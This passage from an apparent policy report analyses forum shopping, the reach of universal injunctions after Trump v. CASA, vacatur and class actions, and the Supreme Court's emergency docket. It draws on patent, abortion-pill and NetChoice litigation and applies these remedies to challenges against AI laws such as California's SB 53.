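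A plaintiff can't choose a panel, but the choice of circuit affects the panel's likely makeup. If Republican presidents appointed 12 of a circuit's 17 judges, a random panel of three will have a Republican-appointed majority about 81% of the time. If they appointed only 5 of the 17, the figure is about 19%.

In *Universal Injunctions on Appeal* (2025), University of Virginia law professor Fischman studied how polarized appeals judges are when they review universal injunctions, covering the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. Of the injunctions that were granted and then appealed, appeals courts narrowed 16% to protect only the plaintiffs, according to Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026). So appeals judges were already narrowing some of these orders before the Supreme Court limited them in 2025. Appeals courts also reversed some injunctions outright. The 16% figure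 doesn't measure how often a different panel would have ruled differently.

### Patent suits follow the judge

Patent cases are the clearest example of what plaintiffs do when they can pick their judge. Patent appeals from every district go to a single court, the Federal Circuit in Washington, so a plaintiff gains nothing by choosing a region for its precedents. Plaintiffs can still choose a district for its trial judge, its local jury and the speed of its schedule.

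For years patent plaintiffs favored eastern Texas, especially Marshall, a town of fewer than 25,000 people. One judge there, T. John Ward, held patent cases to a strict timetable, and plaintiffs won about three-quarters of them. Plaintiffs with strong patents also had reason to file there, so the win rate alone is weak evidence of the court's effect. In 2013 plaintiffs filed 1,513 patent suits in the Eastern District of Texas and 396 in the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024).

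In May 2017 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that, for patent suits, an American company resides only in the state where it is incorporated. A plaintiff can otherwise sue only where the company has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. Within a few years of the ruling, the Eastern District of Texas's share of the country's patent cases fell from more than 40% to about 10%, according to the law firm Finnegan. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, took the lead. It had 19.9% of new cases in the first half of 2018, compared with 11.8% in eastern Texas, according to Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018).

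Plaintiffs then turned to another judge, Alan Albright, a former patent litigator whom Trump appointed to the Western District of Texas in 2018. Albright became the only district judge in Waco. The district received 3% of the country's patent cases in 2018 and 24% in 2021, when Albright alone received 23%, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022). Many technology companies have offices or stores in the district, so plaintiffs could still sue them there after *TC Heartland*. In an apparent reference to Albright, two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, complained to Chief Justice John Roberts that an unnamed Texas judge had "openly solicited cases".

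On July 25, 2022, the Western District's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered the court to randomly assign Waco's patent cases among a dozen judges. Albright's share of the district's patent cases fell from more than 90% to 38% in the first full month, according to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*. It didn't fall further partly because the court kept sending Albright new cases that involved the same patents and parties as cases Albright already had, as RPX's patent analysts explained in *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases*.

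The law firm O'Melveny (2023) compared filings in the five months after the order with the same months a year earlier:

| District | July 25 to December 31, 2021 | July 25 to December 31, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Texas | 434 | 334 | −23% |
| Delaware | 401 | 263 | −34% |
| Eastern Texas | 190 | 210 | +11% |
| Nationwide | 2,641 | 2,561 | −3% |

Patent suits in western Texas fell by about a quarter after Garcia's order to assign them randomly, but Delaware lost even more without such an order. Its chief judge, Colm Connolly, had started requiring plaintiffs to disclose who was paying for their lawsuits, and Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* suggests that this drove away more filings than Garcia's order did. Some plaintiffs who avoided Delaware may have gone to Texas, which would hide part of the effect of Garcia's order. Because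 both changes came in the same year, neither one's effect can be measured precisely.

In the year to August 2024, western Texas received slightly more than 400 patent suits, about half its 2022 total. Eastern Texas received more than 900, and 645 of them went to Rodney Gilstrap, the chief judge, who had signed an order keeping 90% of Marshall's civil cases for himself. Ricardo Bonilla, a lawyer who often represents defendants in these suits, told Bloomberg Law that plaintiffs wanted to avoid the "roulette wheel" in western Texas. In 2025, eastern Texas received 1,245 cases and western Texas 531, according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025*.

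Albright is a Trump appointee and Gilstrap an Obama appointee, and much the same plaintiffs sought out both, so they can't have been choosing judges by party. They seem to have wanted a judge whose procedures they knew, and they were willing to move hundreds of cases to get one. When one court was restricted, many of those cases went to the next. Texas still handled 40.4% of US patent litigation from 2023 to 2025, according to *Data Shows Texas Remains Center of Patent Litigation Universe* (Casady, 2026).

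This evidence shows which courts plaintiffs prefer, but not what they would have won elsewhere. Still, these plaintiffs and their lawyers have money at stake and long experience of both courts. If the judge made no difference, they would have little reason to keep moving.

### One judge and the abortion pill

The challenge to mifepristone, the drug used in the most common form of abortion in the US, shows how much one judge can do and how the system can correct it. According to *District Court Reform*, a doctors' group sued before Judge Kacsmaryk in Amarillo in November 2022, arguing that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had broken the Administrative Procedure Act when it approved the drug in 2000.

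On April 7, 2023, Kacsmaryk suspended the approval nationwide but delayed his order for a week so that the government could appeal. Hours after the ruling, in a case brought by Democratic-led states, Judge Thomas Rice in eastern Washington ordered the FDA not to reduce access to the drug in 17 states and the District of Columbia. If both orders had taken effect, the FDA could hardly have complied with them.

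The Amarillo order never took effect. Within days the Fifth Circuit set aside the suspension of the 2000 approval but left in place limits on later changes that had made the drug easier to get, such as delivery by mail. On April 21 the Supreme Court suspended the whole order while the appeal went on. In August the Fifth Circuit ruled that the challenge to the original approval had probably come too late, but it sided with the doctors on the later changes. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in December 2023.

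The justices unanimously ruled in June 2024 that the doctors lacked standing, because they didn't prescribe mifepristone and the FDA's actions didn't require them to. Their claimed injuries, such as having to treat patients who suffered complications, were too speculative or too loosely connected to the agency's decisions. The justices did not rule on whether the FDA had acted lawfully.

The mifepristone case is strong evidence that the choice of judge changed the first ruling. No Supreme Court justice accepted the plaintiffs' theory of standing, but it had won in the district court and partly won on appeal. The case is weaker evidence about final results, because the drug stayed on the market throughout. Still, the lawsuit left doctors, pharmacies and the manufacturer unsure for 14 months what the rules would be. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho, which had joined the case in Amarillo, continued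 it after the doctors who sued had lost, and Kacsmaryk transferred it to a federal court in Missouri in September 2025.

The quick correction also depended on the Supreme Court intervening within two weeks, in a case that drew national attention. A technical order about reporting duties for AI developers might not draw as much.

### The same plaintiff in different circuits

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has sued one state after another over social media laws since 2021. Its cases come close to a natural experiment because it has made much the same free speech arguments against similar laws in circuits it did not choose. It can't, for example, take an Ohio law to a judge in California.

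The clearest comparison comes from 2021, when Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or hide users' posts. Trial judges blocked both. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida law blocked, reasoning that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression. Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law and called the same activity censorship. The two laws were not identical, but the courts disagreed on the basic legal question, so the answer depended on which circuit the state was in.

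Trump appointees wrote both opinions, Kevin Newsom in the Florida case and Andrew Oldham in the Texas one, so the judges' party does not explain the different results. In July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court threw out both rulings because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. Most of the justices also said the Fifth Circuit had misunderstood the First Amendment.

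NetChoice's other big group of cases concerns children. Many states now require social media companies to check users' ages, get a parent's consent for minors, or both. By the end of 2025, trial judges had ruled on at least eight of these laws.

| State | Circuit | Who appointed the trial judge | Did the judge block the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Eighth | Obama | Yes |
| Ohio | Sixth | Clinton | Yes |
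| Mississippi | Fifth | George W. Bush | Yes, twice |
| Utah | Tenth | Obama | Yes |
| Tennessee | Sixth | Trump | No |
| Florida | Eleventh | Obama | Yes |
| Georgia | Eleventh | Obama | Yes |
| Louisiana | Fifth | Obama | Yes |

NetChoice won seven of the eight, in five circuits. In the eighth, in Tennessee, Judge Eli Richardson found that NetChoice had failed to show irreparable harm, which is usually easy to show in a speech case. He did not find the law constitutional. Ohio and Tennessee are in the same circuit, and NetChoice won an early order in one and lost in the other partly because of how one judge treated that requirement. The table includes only two Republican appointees, one who ruled for NetChoice and one who ruled against it, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the appointing president's party affects rulings at the trial level.

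The results look different on appeal. The Fifth Circuit threw out the first Mississippi injunction in April 2025 and told Judge Halil Ozerden to redo the analysis that *Moody* required. He did so and blocked the law again for NetChoice's members. In July the Fifth Circuit suspended that order without explanation, and the Supreme Court let the suspension stand. In November an Eleventh Circuit panel let Florida enforce its law while the appeal continued. Two Trump appointees voted for the state and an Obama appointee dissented.

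The circuit that had sided with NetChoice in 2022 sided against it three years later. Both the panel and the law were different, and the new law targeted features such as endless scrolling instead of the platforms' choices about posts. The Supreme Court had also strengthened the states' position in June 2025 by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A comparison between circuits is therefore often also a comparison between years, and NetChoice still chooses which laws to challenge.

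NetChoice's results in California also don't fit a simple division of the country into friendly and unfriendly regions. The Ninth Circuit, which has long had a reputation as a liberal court, has ruled both for and against the state. In September 2025 it let California enforce most of a law that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. A year earlier it had kept a block on the part of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required companies to write reports on whether their products could expose children to harmful material. The judges treated the reports as compelled speech because they required companies to give opinions about controversial content.

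That ruling is likely to come up in any free speech challenge to SB 53, which also requires companies to write about the risks of their own products. California can answer that a summary of tests for bioweapons or hacking ability is closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to an opinion about what children should see. Any federal trial judge in California would have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision and decide which of the two SB 53 more closely resembles, but a judge in New York or Illinois would not be bound by it.

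## How far does one judge's order reach after Trump v. CASA?

Choosing a friendly judge helps plaintiffs most when the judge's order protects everyone, as a universal injunction does. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally lack the power to issue such injunctions. Judges can still protect the plaintiffs in a case, and plaintiffs have several ways to get a broader order.

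### What the Court decided

The case concerned President Trump's January 2025 order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to noncitizen parents. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State had blocked the order nationwide. The administration asked the justices only to narrow those injunctions to the people, groups and states that had sued, so the Court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

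Justice Amy Coney Barrett based the majority opinion on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts their general power to issue injunctions. She reasoned that the act allows only the kinds of remedies courts traditionally used, and that those remedies protected only the parties to a case. Universal injunctions therefore "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has granted to federal courts". The Court did not rule on the administration's argument that the Constitution also forbids such injunctions, so Congress could change the rule by statute. Members have introduced bills on judges' remedies.

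After the ruling, an injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs "complete relief" for their own injury. It can still protect them nationwide. If a San Francisco AI developer won an injunction against a federal rule, the government could not enforce the rule against that developer in any state, but a rival in the same city would still have to comply.

The ruling did little to help the citizenship order that prompted it. Within two weeks, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of all the babies the order would affect and blocked it for the whole class. Later that July, the Ninth Circuit upheld a universal injunction for a group of states, because nothing narrower would have protected them. The order never took effect, and on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment.

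Those judges used two of the four main routes to a broad order:

| Route | Legal basis | Whom it protects | Treatment since *CASA* | Works against a state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete relief | Judiciary Act of 1789 | The plaintiffs, and others if no narrower order would work | Judges still grant universal injunctions this way, but less often | Yes |
| Class injunction | Rule 23 of the federal civil rules | Every member of the class | Several judges have certified nationwide classes | Yes |
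| Vacatur | Administrative Procedure Act | Everyone the agency's action covers | Lower courts still treat it as the normal remedy, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to end it | No |
| Suit by a state or association | Rules on standing | The state, or the association's members | Courts have granted both kinds of plaintiff broad orders | Yes, for associations |

### Complete relief

Barrett's example was a neighbor who plays loud music. If one person sues and the judge orders the music turned off, everyone else on the street benefits too, because the judge can't turn it off for only one house.

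Sohoni, a Stanford law professor, notes that some famous injunctions from Trump's first term fit this description, including one against a citizenship question on the census. The census form either asks the question or doesn't. Similarly, if Anthropic had won an injunction against the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, which placed controls on two of its models, users everywhere would have benefited, because the company's injury was that it could not offer the models to them.

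A judge can more easily limit an order to the states that sued when the dispute is about money. If the Commerce Department withheld broadband funds from states with AI laws, a judge could order it to pay California without ordering it to pay Colorado. Each state would have to sue or join someone else's suit to get its funds.

The hard cases are those where a court could issue a narrow order, but it might not work. The states in the citizenship case argued that families move, so an order protecting only babies born in those states would still leave the states with costs from the policy. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider this argument, and the Ninth Circuit accepted it. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a federal rule that barred cloud companies from hosting unreviewed models. An order protecting only the developer would not help if its cloud provider still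 had to turn it away.

The Court gave judges little guidance on when a narrower order is unworkable, but it said that complete relief is the most a judge may grant and that plaintiffs aren't guaranteed it. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in a concurring opinion that judges may not use the complete-relief principle to "revive the universal injunction".

Judges have applied the limit unevenly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a judge in northern Texas refused to give a vaping company a nationwide injunction in February 2026 because it had not explained why it needed one. A judge in Washington State wrote that an order on federal election policy protected only the plaintiffs, but the order barred parts of the policy outright, so everyone benefited. In Minnesota, a judge protected everyone observing or protesting an immigration operation there. The Eighth Circuit suspended that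 order, calling it "just a universal injunction by another name".

### Class injunctions

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Under Rule 23, the judge must find that the group is too large for its members to join the suit individually, that the members share a legal question, and that the named plaintiffs are typical members who will represent the rest fairly. If the class includes everyone a policy affects, an injunction for the class has the same practical effect as a universal injunction.

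A final judgment against a certified class binds all its members, so none of them can bring the same claim before another judge. Until CASA, a plaintiff's failure to win a universal injunction bound nobody else, and an ally could file the same challenge in another district. Certification therefore removes much of the advantage of filing several suits at once.

That protection for the government starts only when the judge certifies the class, which can take months. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court said that courts may grant temporary relief to a class they have not yet certified. People in such a class can benefit from an early win without being bound by a loss. Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that if judges certified nationwide classes carelessly, the universal injunction would "return from the grave". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who also joined the majority,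 expected plaintiffs to use class actions in this way and did not object.

Frontier AI developers might struggle to form a class because there are few of them. Courts often treat 40 members as enough and fewer than about 20 as too few, and probably fewer than 20 companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds in SB 53. A judge would tell them to join the lawsuit as plaintiffs instead. A class makes more sense for a law that covers thousands of businesses, such as Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

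### Vacatur

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law. For decades judges have read "set aside" to mean vacate. An injunction orders officials not to enforce a rule, while vacatur cancels the rule itself, so officials have nothing to enforce against anyone.

Vacatur is also easier to get at the end of a case than a permanent injunction, which requires the plaintiff to prove, among other things, an injury that no other remedy could fix. For vacatur, the plaintiff only has to prove that the agency acted unlawfully, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets a judge postpone an agency's action during the case.

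How far a vacatur reaches depends on how far the agency's action reached. When Judge Lin canceled the Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic, the ruling directly benefited only Anthropic, because the designation named no other company. If a judge vacated a federal reporting rule for all frontier developers, every developer would be free of it, including any that supported it.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges vacate agency actions, doesn't cover the president or the states. A judge can therefore vacate what agencies do to carry out Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, but not the order itself. Nor can a judge use the act to cancel California's SB 53.

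#### The dispute over "set aside"

The Justice Department argues that "set aside" only requires a judge who finds a rule unlawful to disregard it in deciding the case at hand, so the agency can keep applying the rule to everyone else. The department adopted this position in 2018, under Trump, and the Biden administration defended it before the Supreme Court in 2022. Chief Justice John Roberts, who once sat on the appeals court in Washington, called it "fairly radical" and said judges on that court routinely vacated rules.

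Justice Neil Gorsuch made the best-known case for the department's position in a 2023 concurrence that Thomas and Barrett joined. Section 703 of the act lists remedies such as injunctions but not vacatur, and Gorsuch thought it odd that Congress would have left such a powerful remedy for a later section about the scope of judicial review. Opponents of vacatur also argue, as the government did against universal injunctions, that it rewards forum shopping, because a challenger has to win only once.

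Kavanaugh answered in his 2024 concurrence in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* that the department's position was "both novel and wrong". A standard legal dictionary of the 1930s defined "set aside" as to cancel, annul or revoke, and courts had long used the phrase that way. Kavanaugh also pointed to plaintiffs whom a rule does not regulate. For example, if fishermen think a limit on factory wastewater is too lax, a judge can't help them by telling the agency not to apply the limit to them, because it applies to factories. *Vacatur as Complete Relief* (Nachmany, 2025) raises the same problem, which could leave such plaintiffs unable to sue at all if no order could fix their injury.

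If courts could no longer vacate federal rules, that would therefore hurt AI safety groups more than AI companies. A developer that thought a safety rule was too strict could still win an order protecting itself, but a group that thought the rule was too weak, if it had standing, would need the judge to cancel the whole rule and send it back to the agency.

Some scholars avoid the argument about remedies by comparing vacatur to an appeals court throwing out a trial court's judgment. On this view, the limits on injunctions don't apply because the judge is reviewing the agency's decision and isn't ordering anyone to do anything.

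Sohoni also draws on *CASA* itself. English courts of 1789 did not issue injunctions against officials who enforced unconstitutional laws, so the majority relied on American cases from the 1820s to the 1870s to explain why judges may issue even ordinary ones. If court practice decades after a statute can show what the statute allows, Sohoni argues, then practice after 1946 should help show what the Administrative Procedure Act allows, and courts were canceling rules for everyone by the 1950s and 1960s. Critics can reply that the majority cited later practice mainly to show that universal injunctions did not exist, rather than to approve a new remedy.

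#### The case now before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has never settled the question, but it may soon. In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS*, which the Fifth Circuit decided on August 11, 2026, doctors, hospitals and air ambulance companies challenged surprise medical billing rules that told insurers how to calculate a typical price for each service. The court found that the rules lowered this price by letting insurers include "ghost rates", which are prices in a doctor's contract for services the doctor never performs.

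The government's *En Banc Brief for Appellants* (2025) argued that even if the rules were unlawful, the court should limit relief to the plaintiffs. The full Fifth Circuit kept vacatur as its default remedy. The agencies had warned of chaos if insurers had to recalculate their prices, but the majority answered that the act contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle". Judge James Ho, a Trump appointee, agreed with the result but set out the arguments against universal vacatur at length.

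On October 14 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the act allows universal vacatur "and, if so, in what circumstances". The tracking site Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) estimated a 76% chance that the justices would take the case, based on features such as the government being the petitioner. The request was still pending on November 14, when Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026) summarized a Reuters report. If the Court takes the case by mid-January, it would normally rule by early summer 2027.

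Most justices seem to favor keeping vacatur in some form. Kavanaugh has defended it in detail. In an August 2025 emergency ruling on research grants, Roberts and the three liberal justices accepted that a trial judge could vacate agency guidance. Barrett wrote in the same case that a court may vacate unlawful guidance, although she had joined Gorsuch's opinion questioning vacatur two years earlier. But nobody had asked the Court to decide the question in that case, so these statements are only hints of how the justices would rule.

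The justices could also choose a middle position, which the wording of the government's question suggests. They might, for example, allow vacatur only when a narrower order would not give the plaintiffs complete relief. That limit would be hard to apply in the Texas case, because the rules regulate insurers and the plaintiffs are mostly doctors and hospitals.

Vacatur can also help an administration get rid of rules it inherited. A federal judge in Texas approved a consent judgment, meaning a settlement with the force of a court order, that vacated a rule letting immigration courts temporarily close cases. Law360's *High Court Refuses To Undo Texas Immigration Rule Deal* reported that Justice Alito refused a request from three cities and an advocacy group to undo the judgment. If a future administration inherited an AI safety rule it disliked, it could try to settle with a company that sued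 in a friendly court and so avoid the slow process of repealing it.

### Suits by states and associations

An association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, so one lawsuit can protect thousands of companies. In *CASA* the administration argued that associations should not get relief for members they have not identified, but the Court did not decide the issue. The First Circuit has since refused to limit relief under the Administrative Procedure Act to identified members, according to Blank Rome's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. Some judges limit an order to companies that belonged to the association when it sued, so that others can't join just to be protected.

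States have not become more common as plaintiffs since *CASA*, although they looked like the main winners right after the ruling because the majority had taken their argument for a broad injunction more seriously than the arguments of individuals and groups. States were plaintiffs in 7 of the 34 cases with universal injunctions before the ruling and in 3 of the 16 new cases in the year after it, about a fifth each time.

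### One year of orders

These figures come from a July 2026 Congressional Research Service survey of the first year after the ruling. The service searched a legal database for phrases such as "nationwide injunction", then checked the results against news reports and litigation trackers. For the period after *CASA*, it also reviewed the more than 450 federal decisions that cited the ruling. It counted each case once, however many orders the judge issued in it.

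They had found 34 universal injunctions between Trump's inauguration and the ruling. A year later those cases stood as follows:

| Status on June 27, 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Universal injunction still in force | 14 |
| Class injunction in force instead | 2 |
| Class injunction, suspended by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Injunction narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Universal injunction suspended | 2 |
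| Injunction thrown out or withdrawn | 5 |
| Agency action vacated instead | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Case dismissed by agreement or by the plaintiffs | 5 |
| Total | 34 |

*CASA* contributed to only one of the five decisions to throw out an injunction. In four of the five dismissed cases, the government had agreed to stop what the plaintiffs were challenging. Plaintiffs had stopped the policy for everyone in 23 of the 34 cases, counting those four as wins along with the class injunctions still in force, the vacated actions and the Supreme Court's ruling. Appeals were still pending in many of these cases.

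Judges issued universal injunctions in 16 more cases in the year after *CASA*, bringing the total for Trump's second term to 50. The pace fell from about 6.5 cases a month to 1.3. But Trump also issued executive orders more slowly, with 164 in his second term before the ruling and 104 in the year after it. There were about 21 injunctions per 100 executive orders before *CASA* and 15 after it. This is a crude measure, since many of the injunctions concerned agency decisions. Still, the ruling probably reduced universal injunctions by much less than the drop in the monthly rate.

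The survey also misses much of what plaintiffs did instead. It leaves out cases in which the judge certified a class before or when issuing the injunction, including the New Hampshire citizenship order. It also leaves out vacatur and postponement unless the judge also issued an injunction. The researchers think some plaintiffs who would once have asked for a universal injunction used these routes, but could not say how many.

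Some of the 16 are also debatable. The count includes the Washington State order that the judge said was not universal, and the Minnesota order, which applied in only one district.

### Two readings of the ruling

On the day of the decision, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that a citizenship case in Oregon would "only affect the plaintiff in Oregon". When the New Hampshire judge certified a class two weeks later, a White House spokesman accused the judge of "abusing class action certification procedures". Solicitor General John Sauer later told the Supreme Court that a trial judge in California had "flouted" *CASA*. That judge had explained why only a broad order would protect the plaintiffs, and the Ninth Circuit had agreed.

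Sohoni argues that the administration misdescribes the Court's decision. The justices ruled out one way to issue a broad order and expressly left others undecided, so a judge who uses one of them is following *CASA*. Sohoni filed a brief in the case supporting the side that lost, so she is not neutral, but the opinions support her reading. Kavanaugh, one of the six justices in the majority, wrote that judges could still grant "the functional equivalent of a universal injunction" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the three dissenters urged parents to file class actions.

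The administration's policy argument is stronger. The Justice Department has long objected that a single trial judge should not be able to stop a national policy, and a judge can still do so by vacating a rule or certifying a nationwide class. But the majority in *CASA* called the policy arguments about universal injunctions "beside the point" and relied on the statute. Justice Alito shared this concern about nationwide classes, writing that unless judges applied Rule 23 strictly, the decision would be "of little more than minor academic interest". The Court may yet narrow the remaining routes, but it has not done so, and lower courts have to follow the existing rules.

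### Orders against a state law

The survey does not count orders against states, although most AI safety law is state law. The Supreme Court had already signaled its view of such orders in an emergency ruling on April 15, 2024, *Labrador v. Poe*. Two transgender teenagers and their parents had challenged an Idaho law banning certain medical treatments for minors, and a federal judge blocked the law for everyone in the state, partly because a narrower order would force the teenagers, who had sued under pseudonyms, to reveal themselves to doctors and pharmacists. The Supreme Court let Idaho enforce the law against everyone except the plaintiffs. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, objected that the judge had blocked even the ban on surgery, though neither teenager wanted surgery.

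The Idaho case produced no majority opinion, so it left the general rule unsettled. *CASA* largely settled it, because the Judiciary Act governs federal judges' injunctions against both federal and state officials, and the Court described its question as one about blocking any "executive or legislative policy".

If OpenAI sued alone and persuaded a federal judge that SB 53's reporting duties violate the First Amendment, the judge's order could normally protect only OpenAI from enforcement by California's attorney general. Anthropic and Google would still have to comply. But there are so few large frontier developers that an order limited to the plaintiffs may be enough to undo much of the law.

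The order would also bind only the defendants, so an injunction against the attorney general would not stop employees from suing a developer for retaliation under SB 53. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let abortion clinics block a Texas law by suing the state's judges, court clerks and attorney general, because private citizens enforced it.

*CASA* also helps states because the majority repeated an earlier statement that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from enforcing its statutes. California can cite this when a judge weighs the harm to each side, and lower courts have already relied on the passage to deny or narrow injunctions. A developer with a strong free speech claim can answer that it suffers irreparable harm too, so the decision would depend on who is likely to win the case.

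An order that protects only the plaintiff can still help other companies. If the Ninth Circuit held in OpenAI's case that part of SB 53 was unconstitutional, every federal trial judge in California would have to follow that holding, and other developers could quickly get their own injunctions. The attorney general might stop enforcing that part against anyone. But a company that ignored the law without an injunction would risk penalties, since the Supreme Court could reverse the ruling and the state could then penalize violations from the months in between. Even a preliminary injunction may not fully protect a company from later penalties if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Two justices disagreed on this question in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), and the Court has never resolved it.

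None of these limits apply in state court. *CASA* interprets a statute about federal courts, and each state decides what remedies its own judges can grant. If a developer challenged SB 53 in a California court, the judge could block the law for every developer, as far as California law allows.

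## What does the Supreme Court's emergency docket add?

A higher court can suspend a trial judge's order, and the Supreme Court can do so within weeks through its emergency docket, also called the shadow docket. The justices decide these urgent requests without the full briefing and oral argument of an ordinary case. Their rulings are temporary, but they determine whether a law or policy applies during the years it takes courts to decide whether it is legal.

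### How an application works

The government or a private party can ask the Supreme Court to suspend a lower court's order while an appeal continues. If a court of appeals has already suspended a trial judge's order, the side that won before that judge can ask the justices to restore it. The application goes first to the justice assigned to the circuit where the case arose. Justice Elena Kagan covers the Ninth Circuit, so a request about California's SB 53 would go to her. That justice can deny a request alone but usually refers a serious one to all nine, and it takes five votes to grant it. Plaintiffs therefore gain little by choosing a circuit for its justice.

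A dispute over a Texas law is a typical example. The law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, as AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) explained. A trial judge blocked it in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit suspended that ruling. The docket of the Supreme Court's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) lists what happened next:

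- On June 10, a student group asked Justice Samuel Alito, who covers the Fifth Circuit, to lift the suspension.
- On June 15, Alito gave Texas a week to respond.
- Between June 18 and June 23, outside groups filed eight briefs.
- On June 22, Texas responded, and the students replied two days later.
- On July 6, Alito referred the request to the full Court, which denied it.

The whole process took 26 days. The justices held no hearing and gave no reasons.

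A single justice can also briefly pause a lower court's order with an "administrative stay", which is meant to give the full Court time to act. In August 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts used a one-sentence stay to let construction of a new White House ballroom continue after a trial judge had ordered the above-ground work to stop. Vladeck (2026) objects in *Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom* that the justices follow no clear standard for these stays. Even a stay of a few days can matter. If a judge had ordered a developer not to publish a model's weights, the developer could publish them during the stay, and nobody could take them back.

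An ordinary challenge to a presidential action takes years to reach a final ruling, according to Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0*. The Supreme Court decides emergency applications far faster. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* (2025) gives the dates for 25 federal applications that the Court decided that year. The median time from filing to decision was 18 days. The fastest took three days, and the slowest, *Trump v. CASA*, took 106 because the justices heard oral argument.

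### What the applicant has to show

The Supreme Court restated its test for a stay in the mail-in ballot case in August 2026, when it suspended a ruling against President Trump's executive order on elections. Under *Trump v. California* (2026), the government must show that it is likely to win its appeal and to suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The balance of hardships must not weigh against the government, and the case must raise a significant legal question. The Court called the first two requirements "the most critical".

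The government can meet the first requirement without showing that its policy is legal. In the election case, the government met it because the states probably lacked standing, so the justices let the government carry out the order without deciding whether it was constitutional.

Part of that opinion also makes the December 2025 order on AI harder for states to challenge. The election order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible voters, and the Court held that setting such priorities does not by itself injure a state. A state that sued over the AI Litigation Task Force would probably lack standing for the same reason. Spending money to prepare for a suit by the task force would not help, because the Court also held that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money on a threat that may never materialize.

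The second requirement, irreparable harm, has become easier for governments to meet. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has recently tended to find such harm whenever a judge blocks a government policy. If the government nearly always meets this requirement, the outcome depends mostly on who is likely to win the case.

### Why the orders often lack reasons

The Court may issue an emergency order without a written opinion because the justices have little time and those who agree on the result may not agree on why. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also argued, in the 2024 Idaho case on medical treatment for transgender minors, that an opinion written so early could lock the Court into a view it had not fully considered.

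The Court sometimes explains its emergency rulings at length, as it did in *CASA* and the election case. According to *Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026), by 2026 the justices seemed to have committed to writing opinions when they granted emergency requests. But on September 29 they suspended a ruling on deportations to third countries without explanation, though they agreed to hear the case in December. Some members of Congress want to require the Court to give written reasons.

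### How often the government wins

By late September 2026, the Trump administration had filed 41 emergency applications in its second term, more than the Bush, Obama and Biden administrations combined (Walker, 2026, *Trump's shadow docket blitz hits a new milestone*). The administration has won most of its applications. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 orders in cases related to the administration between January 2025 and January 2026, of which 21 (78%) favored Trump.

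Of the 25 federal applications on Ballotpedia's list, the Court granted 19, granted two in part and denied four, one of them because the dispute was already over. In each of the 19 grants, at least one of the three Democratic appointees (Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson) publicly dissented. In 13, all three dissented and no Republican appointee joined them. Roberts sided with them in one other case and Amy Coney Barrett in another, and the government won both 5 to 4.

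The government's success rate overstates how often it can overturn a judge's order, because the solicitor general chooses which losses to take to the Court. The rate also leaves out cases the justices put off. In October 2025 they declined to rule right away on whether Trump could fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, so she kept the job while they considered the case. Bloomberg Law quotes a scholar who calls such delays "a form of defeat for the administration".

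The Congressional Research Service's list of universal injunctions gives a better sense of the odds of a Supreme Court stay. Of the 34 cases in which judges had blocked a Trump policy for everyone before *CASA*, the list shows stays in six. That count excludes *CASA* itself, in which the Court narrowed the citizenship injunctions.

| What the trial judge had blocked | Trial court | Days from application to stay | Status on June 27, 2026 |
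|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transgender troops | Western Washington | 12 | Still suspended |
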